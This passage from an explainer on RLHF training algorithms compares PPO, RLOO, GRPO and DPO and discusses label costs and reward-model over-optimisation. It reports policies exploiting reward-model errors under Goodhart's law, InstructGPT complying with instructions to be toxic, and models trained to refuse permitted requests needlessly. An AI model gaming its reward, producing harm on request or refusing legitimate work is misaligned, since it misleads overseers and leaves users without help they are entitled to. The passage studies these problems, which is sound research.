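InstructGPT provided the strongest early evidence for the method as a whole. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a pretrained model of the same size, 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good answers, the figure was still 71 per cent. Labellers even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

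These figures measure all three stages of training together. InstructGPT beat the model tuned only on demonstrations about 73 per cent of the time, which is a better guide to what the reward model and PPO added. This result cannot show that PPO was the right algorithm, because the comparison included no other way of using the same reward model.

The results on harm were much weaker. Ouyang and colleagues tested toxicity on a public set of prompts, many of them chosen because they tend to draw out toxic text, and varied the instruction that came with them:

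- With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.
- With no such instruction, the advantage disappeared.
- With an instruction to be toxic, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's.

Human raters confirmed the pattern for the first two conditions. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

The pattern makes sense given what the reward measured. Labellers put helpfulness first during training, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The model had learned to follow instructions, so it complied whether it was told to be respectful or toxic. A model trained on the same reward with a more efficient algorithm would probably have followed both instructions more faithfully. The researchers say that perhaps the model's greatest limitation is that in most cases it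 does what the user says, even when that could cause harm.

Labellers also marked whether each output contained such things as violent content, harmful advice or abuse of a protected group. On ordinary customers' prompts, these labels were too rare for the researchers to find a statistically significant difference between models. A study can therefore find a large gain in general preference and still provide almost no information about uncommon failures.

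### Whether language models need PPO's safeguards

PPO's clipping and value model guard against unstable updates and noisy gradients. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that these problems are rare when fine-tuning a language model. They attribute PPO's standing in the field to its use in influential early papers, and they object that it can require expert tuning and four large models in memory at once.

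Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a language model, unlike a simulated robot, has already been pretrained and fine-tuned before reinforcement learning begins. At each step it therefore puts nearly all its probability on a few of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. With so few likely choices, the gradient estimates vary less and a destructive update is less likely. The value model reduces noise further but introduces bias whenever its predictions are wrong, and they think the bias outweighs the benefit when there is little noise to remove.

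They tested this first by varying $\lambda$, the setting that controls how far PPO relies on the value model's intermediate predictions. Reward rose steadily as they moved $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, where the intermediate predictions cancel out. Next they removed clipping, which made no meaningful difference to learning. Clipping had affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, because the policy moved so little between batches. Removing the probability ratio as well gave, if anything, a slight improvement.

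The last step removed the value model. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, treats the whole response as one action and multiplies its gradient by the reward minus a baseline, here a running average of all rewards so far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses a better baseline. It generates $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{(R_1 + \dots + R_k) - R_i}{k-1}$$

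Suppose the policy answers the request for a scam email four times, with one refusal that scores 3 and three emails that score 1. The refusal's baseline is the average score of the three emails, which is 1, so its advantage is +2. Each email's baseline is the average of 3, 1 and 1, or 1.67, so its advantage is −0.67. Because the baselines come from the other rollouts, there is no need to train a separate value model to predict rewards.

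Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on summarisation and on Anthropic's dialogue data, using two open models, Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and Llama (7 billion). They used GPT-4 to measure how often each trained model's response beat the one in the dataset.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four rollouts per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
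| RLOO, two rollouts per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with learned baseline, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The PPO figures should be treated with some suspicion. On dialogue with Llama, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, perhaps a dozen words, while RLOO's averaged about 60. A run that ends in such short replies has probably gone wrong, so its 32 per cent is weak evidence of how PPO performs when it is working properly. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that a basic version of PPO with small batches cut a model's success rate on introductory programming problems from 38.6 to 18.0 per cent. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference model raised the rate to 44.4 per cent, but the same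 changes had little effect on dialogue.

In the rows without clipping, REINFORCE with no value model matched or slightly outperformed the version with a learned baseline in every column. Dropping the value model therefore does not seem to hurt performance when the model is pretrained and the data is only lightly reused. This more modest conclusion does not depend on the quality of the PPO runs.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and took up to 16 passes over each batch of rollouts. A clipped method became unstable at around 8 passes and in most configurations collapsed by 16. Training lasted longer when they replaced clipping with a penalty that grows with the square of the ratio's distance from 1, which pushes the ratio back when it has moved too far. It seems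 that a safeguard hardly matters when each batch is reused only a few times, but that clipping is too weak for many passes.

Neither of these experiments measures safety separately. The dialogue data in *Back to Basics* mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and a single win rate covers both. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that where one bad response can do serious harm, the spread of rewards matters as well as the average. PPO had the narrowest spread of any method they tested, possibly because its replies were very short.

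### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which dates from 2024, also replaces the value model with a group of rollouts on the same prompt, but it keeps PPO's clipped ratio. As Çağatan and colleagues set it out, each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

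Every token in the response gets this advantage, and the KL penalty goes into the objective instead of the reward. For the four responses to the scam request, the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each email gets −0.58.

Dividing by the standard deviation means that the advantages would have been the same if the refusal had scored only 1.02 and the emails 1.00. This keeps the size of updates steady when rewards differ greatly between prompts, which helps with mathematics problems of varying difficulty. With a learned reward model, however, a tiny and possibly mistaken difference in score can count as much as a decisive one. If all four responses had been scam emails with the same score, every advantage would have been zero under GRPO or RLOO, and the policy would have learned nothing from the prompt.

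### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with reinforcement learning and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

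The troublesome sum $Z$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels. Let $h(y)$ stand for $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the change that training has made to a response's log-probability. Substituting the policy for the reward in the reward model's loss then gives a loss for the policy, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

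$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c) - h(y_r)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, both values of $h$ are zero, and the implied preference is 50 per cent. If training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves that of the scam email, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implied preference rises to only 53 per cent, so the loss continues to favour widening the gap. Matching a labeller who prefers the refusal 73 per cent of the time requires the odds between the two responses to shift by a factor of about 22,000. PPO has the same target when the reward gap is 1, but DPO trains towards it without rollouts, a separate reward model or a value model.

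A drawback of DPO is that its loss constrains only the responses in the comparisons. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the reference model produces responses A and B half the time each and never produces C, and the only comparison prefers A to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when B has probability zero, even if A then has 10 per cent and C has 90. PPO could not reach this result, because the KL penalty rules out a response that the reference model never gives. The example is extreme, since real language models give every response some probability, but a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses showed a milder version of the problem. DPO raised the probability of one response that no comparison covered from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses rare. A reward model can also misjudge responses unlike those in its training data, but PPO samples such responses during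 training and applies the penalty to them.

### Controlled comparisons of PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues also ran the most direct test on safety. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 using a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons, in which experts had labelled each response as safe or unsafe, and they ranked safety above helpfulness when setting the preference. Automatic evaluators released with the dataset, but not used in training, scored the results. Helpfulness is measured relative to a model that the dataset's creators released, so a negative figure means the trained model was less helpful.

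| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO, after extra fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | +4.47 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after the same extra fine-tuning | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| As above, without pairs where both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| As above, also without pairs where both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
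| Iterated DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

Trained on the same data, PPO made almost all responses safe, while plain DPO left nearly half unsafe. Much of DPO's shortfall came from a mismatch between the data and the model. Extra fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses brought the reference model closer to the comparison data and raised the safe share by 16 points. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it by another 9. One plausible reason is that DPO makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, even when both are harmful. A reward model trained on the same pair can still rank a refusal above both.

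The last two rows matter most for judging PPO. In iterated DPO, the current model generates new responses, a learned reward model labels which is better, and DPO trains on the result. This matched PPO's safety rate without clipping or a value model, but the resulting model was considerably less helpful. Safety in this experiment therefore seems to have depended mainly on training the model on its own responses, and PPO is only one way to do that. The gap between PPO and DPO was also narrower when training started from the first Llama model, with DPO reaching 93.1 per cent and PPO 98.6.

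Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two algorithms more broadly. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with each algorithm on the same five sets of comparisons, using one set at a time, and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. Its largest gains were 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety, but it scored 2.5 points lower on truthfulness.

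PPO's safety advantage over DPO came from only one of the five datasets, a set of comparisons by volunteers who chat with anonymous models on the website Chatbot Arena. PPO scored 79.4 on it and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets the difference ranged from −0.7 to +0.6 points, and its average slightly favoured DPO. The model had scored 91.8 before any of this training, so both algorithms made it less safe on the Chatbot Arena data, though PPO did so by less. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. The choice of dataset changed the safety score by more than 20 points, far more than the choice of algorithm did on any of the other four datasets.

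### Which method uses samples better

Researchers disagree about whether PPO or DPO is more efficient, and part of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

Given the same human comparisons, PPO performed slightly better in the study by Ivison and colleagues and much better in the one by Xu and colleagues. The reward model makes this possible by extending the labellers' judgements to responses that no labeller saw. Those extended judgements can be wrong, and no algorithm that relies on them can detect the errors.

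Unlike PPO, plain DPO uses no rollouts, and Ivison and colleagues call it more efficient in compute, speed and engineering effort for that reason. Iterated DPO loses part of this advantage because it generates fresh responses in each round, although a reward model can label them without further human work.

The comparison among methods that do use rollouts is more informative. Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with a form of rejection sampling that trains only on the best response to each prompt. RLOO with two rollouts per prompt matched or beat rejection sampling with four, measured by reward. RLOO also learns from the bad responses, which rejection sampling discards. This saves samples in safety tuning, where a harmful response with a low score is direct evidence of what to avoid.

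### What remains of PPO

Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, write that RLHF increasingly relies on methods without a value model, such as GRPO and RLOO, because a value model adds to memory and compute demands and tends to make training unstable. Çağatan and colleagues (2026) still count PPO among the dominant algorithms, together with GRPO and its variants. The two claims are compatible because PPO's successors retain much of it.

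| Method | Learns from fresh rollouts | Value model | Clipped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A2C, as in Sparrow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | No | No |
| REINFORCE and RLOO | Yes | No | No |
| GRPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| DPO | No | No | No |
| Iterated DPO | Yes, in rounds | No | No |

GRPO is close to PPO, with one part replaced. Hwang and Kim's method keeps PPO's name and clipped ratio but has no value model. It generates and scores complete responses but updates the policy only on a randomly chosen opening portion of each. To keep the gradient correct on average, it gives extra weight to tokens that are less likely to be included. In reasoning tasks, the opening often determines whether the answer will be right, so the later tokens add little to the update. Updating on only part of each response reduces the compute per update, but every rollout must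 still be generated in full.

The purpose of the training has changed too. Çağatan and colleagues use GRPO for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and RLOO for training on human preferences. Gains on checkable problems do not necessarily carry over to judgements of harm, where the reward comes from a model of what labellers prefer. In their preference training, for example, RLOO with clipping lowered a model's score on an instruction-following test from 59.6 to 47.0. With the quadratic penalty, the score fell only to 55.6. The researchers report no safety tests.

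There is less evidence about commercial models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta documented their use of PPO in their 2022 and 2023 papers. Xu and colleagues, writing in 2024, describe ChatGPT and Claude as products of PPO, but for Claude they cite the chat service's web address rather than a technical report. The two papers from 2026 come mostly from university researchers and describe the published literature. They are good evidence that value models have fallen out of favour in research, but they provide little evidence about which algorithm any particular company now uses to make its assistant refuse harmful requests.

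## What human comparisons and training samples cost

OpenAI and Anthropic each published enough detail about their 2022 assistants to show what went into training them.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People who judged responses | About 40 contractors | Crowdworkers, about 20 of whom supplied 80% of the data |
| Prompts with human demonstrations | 12,725 | None |
| Human judgements | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses on 33,207 prompts | About 162,000 comparisons, 44,000 of them from red teaming |
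| Prompts for PPO | 31,144 | 137,000 from collected conversations and 369,000 written by a model |
| Agreement between judges | 72.6% among labellers | About 63% between researchers and crowdworkers |

Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each labeller by asking for rankings. Four ranked responses contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36, so the rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties that the researchers dropped. Those pairs are less informative than the same number of separate comparisons because they share responses. When the researchers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from each prompt in the same training step.

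Stiennon and colleagues had used about 65,000 comparisons for a single task, summarising posts. Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2.

Only a small part of InstructGPT's data concerned harm. Labellers marked 6.9 per cent of the reward-model prompts as containing sensitive content and 0.4 per cent as containing an explicit safety constraint. They did not check every prompt for every label, but across the whole set those shares would be about 2,300 and 130 prompts. Anthropic's red-teaming dataset was much larger, but Bai and colleagues collected 42,000 comparisons from their earliest model and only 2,000 from later, better ones.

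InstructGPT's PPO training generated 256,000 rollouts from 31,000 prompts, about eight for each prompt, in 500 batches of 512. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, PPO training with the pretraining term took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute. (One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second for a day.) Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9, and pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. PPO therefore used about twelve times as much compute as fine-tuning on demonstrations, but less than 2 per cent as much as pretraining. On these figures, a lack of compute was not the reason OpenAI didn't train on more rollouts.

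### The price and reliability of a label

Human judgements are expensive and slow to arrange. Collecting them well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF. A smaller contract with a data company costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. Developers can expect to throw away more of the early batches, while they and the company are still settling the instructions. Expert labour is scarcer, and developers who want comparisons in mathematics or programming have to book experts weeks ahead. Lambert gives totals for whole contracts, not a price per comparison, and describes data collection as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Many new teams avoid the expense by using AI-generated labels or a reward model that someone else has trained.

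The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project agreed 73 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every pair were equally hard and labellers decided independently, 73 per cent agreement would mean that each labeller picked the more popular response about 84 per cent of the time, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$. The 63 per cent agreement at Anthropic would correspond to about 75 per cent. Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement, hoping that varied data would make up for less checking.

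Asking several people about each pair would reduce the noise, but because of the cost, most of InstructGPT's comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. Some of the disagreement reflects different views of what a good response is, rather than noise. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on comparisons from four fifths of their labellers and predicting the choices of the rest. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent, against 72.4 per cent for labellers whose choices were in the training data. The small gap suggests that the labellers mostly shared a standard, though OpenAI had hired them partly for their agreement with its own researchers.

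### One set of comparisons, any number of rollouts

A reward model trained on a set of human comparisons can score any number of rollouts, so InstructGPT's 256,000 rollouts needed no labels beyond the original rankings.

Anthropic also limited how many prompts people had to write. Bai and colleagues showed a large language model about ten good queries written by people and had it write similar ones. PPO improved the policy about as much per sample on these prompts as on the crowdworkers' prompts, so the researchers used both.

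Training the reward model repeatedly on the same comparisons adds no information about what people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that four passes over one set of comparisons gave no better final result than one pass, whereas a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better one. A developer can easily generate more rollouts, but the evidence behind their scores stays fixed, and beyond some point the extra rollouts make the model worse.

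### Over-optimisation

Every reward model makes errors, and PPO raises the probability of high-scoring responses even when the scores are wrong. Early in training, most of the gain in score reflects real improvement. Later, more and more of it comes from responses that the reward model scores too highly, and quality as people would judge it stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

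Simple statistics accounts for part of the shortfall. Suppose a response's score is its true quality $X$ plus an unrelated error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of a response that scores $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If errors vary as much as quality does, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Under this formula, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the responses that labellers compared. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

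Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by splitting about 140,000 comparisons into two halves and training a separate reward model on each. They used one model to train a policy with PPO and the other only to check the results, so the policy could not learn to exploit errors specific to the checking model. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the checking model did, so part of the apparent progress came from exploiting errors that the checking model did not share. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem than smaller ones.

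The 150,000 figure is specific to that set-up, in which responses were at most 32 tokens long. The test can also miss errors that both reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. If both halves of the data led their models to overrate confident-sounding answers, for example, the two scores would rise together while quality fell. The agreement between the scores therefore does not prove that training was sound before 150,000 samples.

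### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a great many human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and called them the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against one of these models while recording the gold reward.

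With PPO, the gold reward followed a simple curve. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. Then

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. The formula does not hold very close to $d = 0$. Elsewhere, $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises and $\beta$ how soon it turns down. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$.

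The true reward depends heavily on $\beta$. For example, with invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, it peaks at a distance of 4.5 with a gain of 1.8, and the gain falls to zero by a distance of 12.2. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak to 10.3 and raises the gain there to 3.1. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$.

Reward models of every size did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and optimising against them achieved little. Above that threshold, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula linking the number of comparisons to $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

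Over-optimisation also occurs with other methods, so replacing PPO with one of its successors does not avoid the problem. When the researchers ran the same tests with best-of-$n$ sampling, which is rejection sampling from $n$ responses without the fine-tuning afterwards, the gold reward again rose and then fell. At equal scores from the small reward model, the curves for the two methods looked alike, though PPO reached a slightly higher peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the same rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO.

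In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty, which is meant to limit this problem, helped no more than stopping training early would have. Policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold reward when they had moved the same distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Their experiments probably understate the problem in real training. The small reward models were trained to match another model, which always labelled the response with the higher gold score as better. The experiments leave out a further gap that arises with real labellers, between what people choose and what they want.

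### Fresh comparisons

If the reward model fails because the policy's responses have moved away from those the reward model was trained on, an obvious remedy is to collect comparisons of the new responses. Bai and colleagues did this about once a week for five weeks. Crowdworkers talked to the latest policies and chose between their responses. The researchers added these choices to the existing data, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. They collected 22,000 further comparisons this way, all about helpfulness.

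The resulting assistant was better, but it had also been trained on about 20 per cent more data and with improved settings. To separate these effects, the researchers trained two policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. The reward model for the first policy was trained on 44,000 comparisons of the earliest model's responses. The reward model for the second was trained on about 15,000 comparisons each of responses from the earliest model, responses picked by rejection sampling, and responses from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

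The experiment shows that the source of comparisons matters as well as their number. It does not show how much the weekly updates contributed, because they supplied only a third of the mixture and rejection sampling supplied another third. The crowdworkers also changed over the project and probably improved, so the later labels may have been better. Since both policies trained on helpfulness alone, the result does not establish that refreshing data reduces harm.

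Refreshed labels are harder to get right because the differences between responses become subtler as the responses improve. The final reward model predicted 74 per cent of choices between responses from the earliest model, 70 per cent between those from rejection sampling and 67 per cent between those from the weekly policies. PPO also makes a policy's responses less varied, which leaves less to compare, so the researchers gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

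Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances add up, the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta\, d \log k$$

so the rounds add $\beta d \log k$. With the first pair of invented values above and a distance of 4.5, four rounds would add 2.5 to a gain of 1.8. The logarithm means that going from one round to two helps as much as going from four to eight, and each round needs new labels. The formula must also fail for very short rounds. It is a calculation from single-round experiments, not a measurement of repeated training.

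### How much more labels help

Buying more comparisons of the same kind has sharply diminishing returns. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models on helpfulness data, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons $D$ and of the number of parameters $P$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

With natural logarithms, each doubling of the data adds about one percentage point. At 80,000 comparisons, gaining a point takes another 80,000 labels, and the next point takes 160,000 more.

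Accuracy is only a means to a better policy, and Aouad and colleagues asked how the policy's true reward depends on the number of comparisons. They proved an upper limit in a simplified model where the true qualities of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$,

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

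where $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the second term is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about any others. Even with perfect knowledge of those responses, a policy could do no better than pick the best relevant one, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it.

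The formula also implies that the policy should be trained until its KL divergence reaches about $\log(pM)$. Going far above this value risks over-optimisation, and stopping below it misses some of the possible improvement. Because the target grows logarithmically, ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 units.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model label $M$ pairs, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true reward, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1 per cent. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell apart, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted better for the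 larger reward models. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing $M$ 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by just 40 per cent. The pattern persisted when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

This is the best recent evidence of diminishing returns, although a model supplied the labels and the researchers selected among existing responses without training a policy. Hou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about RLHF itself in *Does RLHF scale?* (2024). In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) summarise that paper as finding that large increases in preference data brought only insignificant gains, and they argue that current techniques are to blame.

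### Choosing which comparisons to buy

The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved assumes somebody picks the pairs in advance, knowing nothing about which responses are good. Most of the comparisons described so far used pairs that a model happened to generate, and many of those pairs are uninformative. If two responses give the same answer in different words, or one is obviously worse, the labeller's choice adds almost nothing to what the reward model could already predict.

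Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. Alongside its main output, it has 100 small networks that each predict the reward. Each network combines a part with fixed random weights and a part that learns from the choices. Training brings the 100 predictions together where there is plenty of data, but the random parts keep them apart where there is little.

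For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. For every pair, each of the 100 small networks gives a probability that a person would prefer one response to the other. The program then asks a person to choose between the two responses in the pair where these probabilities vary most. The variance measures how much the networks differ, so it is zero if they all give 50 per cent, even though the outcome is then hardest to predict. If half give 90 per cent and half give 10, the variance is 0.16, and the person's choice will show which half is closer to the truth.

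In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral", which are different answers, so a choice between them is informative.

The method also updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 choices instead of waiting for all the data. Earlier attempts to do this tended to collapse after a number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the signal that raises or lowers a response's probability.

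Asghari and colleagues tested their method on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, using up to 200,000 prompts. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. In offline RLHF, all the comparisons come from the initial model and are collected before the policy changes. They put the gains in earlier work on active choice at two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts.

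They also project that a million choices would give the same results as a billion with offline RLHF, a 1,000-fold saving. They extrapolated this from curves fitted to each method's results, extending the one for offline RLHF to 5,000 times the largest amount of data they had used. A small error in that curve could greatly change the projected saving.

Even the tenfold figure may not hold for human labellers, because the experiments only simulated them. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made every choice according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and it also judged the final results. Real labellers get tired, differ from one another and may find the most informative pairs the hardest to judge, and the simulation includes none of this. Offline RLHF is also a weak baseline, since developers such as Anthropic were already refreshing their data in 2022. In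 the same experiments, retraining at intervals on fresh data also did much better than offline RLHF, so choosing informative pairs accounts for only part of the saving.

All the versions that Asghari and colleagues compared, including the offline one, updated the policy with similar variants of REINFORCE. None used PPO, so the study does not show that PPO wastes labels. The saving in labels came mainly from when and how the choices were collected, and it required more rollouts. For every batch of 64 choices, the version that updates continuously generates 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 32 rollouts per choice, while the offline version generates about four per choice. The trade is worthwhile where labels are expensive and compute is cheap.

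*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem without a reward model, by building on DPO. Its method records which kinds of difference between responses past comparisons have covered. It represents each pair of responses as a vector $\psi$, the difference between the policy network's internal representations of the two, and sums the outer products of past vectors in a matrix $V = \lambda I + \sum \psi\psi^\top$. A pair's exploration bonus grows with $\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}$. If $\lambda = 1$ and 99 past comparisons all had the same unit vector, this quantity is 0.1 for another pair with that vector and 1 for a pair whose unit vector is orthogonal to it. The bonus encourages the policy to keep generating responses that a few early comparisons might otherwise have made it abandon. Zhang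 and colleagues report that the method is more sample-efficient than several existing ones.

Savings of this kind would be especially useful in red teaming, but Asghari and colleagues did not test safety separately. They used prompts on topics such as writing, programming and mathematics, and summarised the results with a single win rate. Their method also selects only among the policy's responses to prompts it is given, and they leave the choice of informative prompts to future work.

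## How the safety reward is built, and why models refuse too much

A safety reward should be low both when the policy helps to plan a bank robbery and when it refuses to discuss a famous robbery with a history student. Anthropic and OpenAI both found it much easier to penalise harmful help than needless refusal, and both trained models that refused far too much.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified policy with three kinds of response that OpenAI's researchers wanted from a chat model.

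| Request | Response the policy asks for |
|---|---|
| Advice on committing a crime, such as writing malware | A short apology and a statement that the model can't help, without a lecture |
| Instructions for self-harm | A refusal that acknowledges how the user feels |
| Harmless work on a harmful subject, such as classifying or summarising hate speech | A full answer |

The last row needs the most judgement, because harmless requests can use the same words as harmful ones. One test prompt, "How can I kill a Python process?", is about stopping a computer program.

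### Why refusal is cheap to learn

A model can refuse every harmful request with the same stock sentence, so to refuse well it needs little more than the ability to recognise such requests. Bai and colleagues think "I can't answer that" is probably enough to get a very good score on red-teaming prompts. Recognising harmful requests is not very hard either, since the same researchers could reject most of them with a detector of unusual inputs that needed few or no harmful examples. A helpful answer, by contrast, has to be right about its particular subject, and with a borderline request the model must also decide which parts to answer.

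The size of the rewards can tip the balance further. Suppose the policy cannot tell whether a request is harmful and the probability that it is harmful is $q$. Let $g$ be the amount by which an answer outscores a refusal if the request is harmless, and $h$ the amount by which a refusal outscores an answer if it is harmful. Answering earns more on average only if $(1-q)g > qh$, which means

$$q < \frac{g}{g+h}$$

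If $g$ and $h$ are both 2, the policy maximises its expected reward by answering whenever the request is more likely to be harmless than harmful. If $g$ falls to 0.1 and $h$ stays at 2, it does so by refusing any request with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being harmful.

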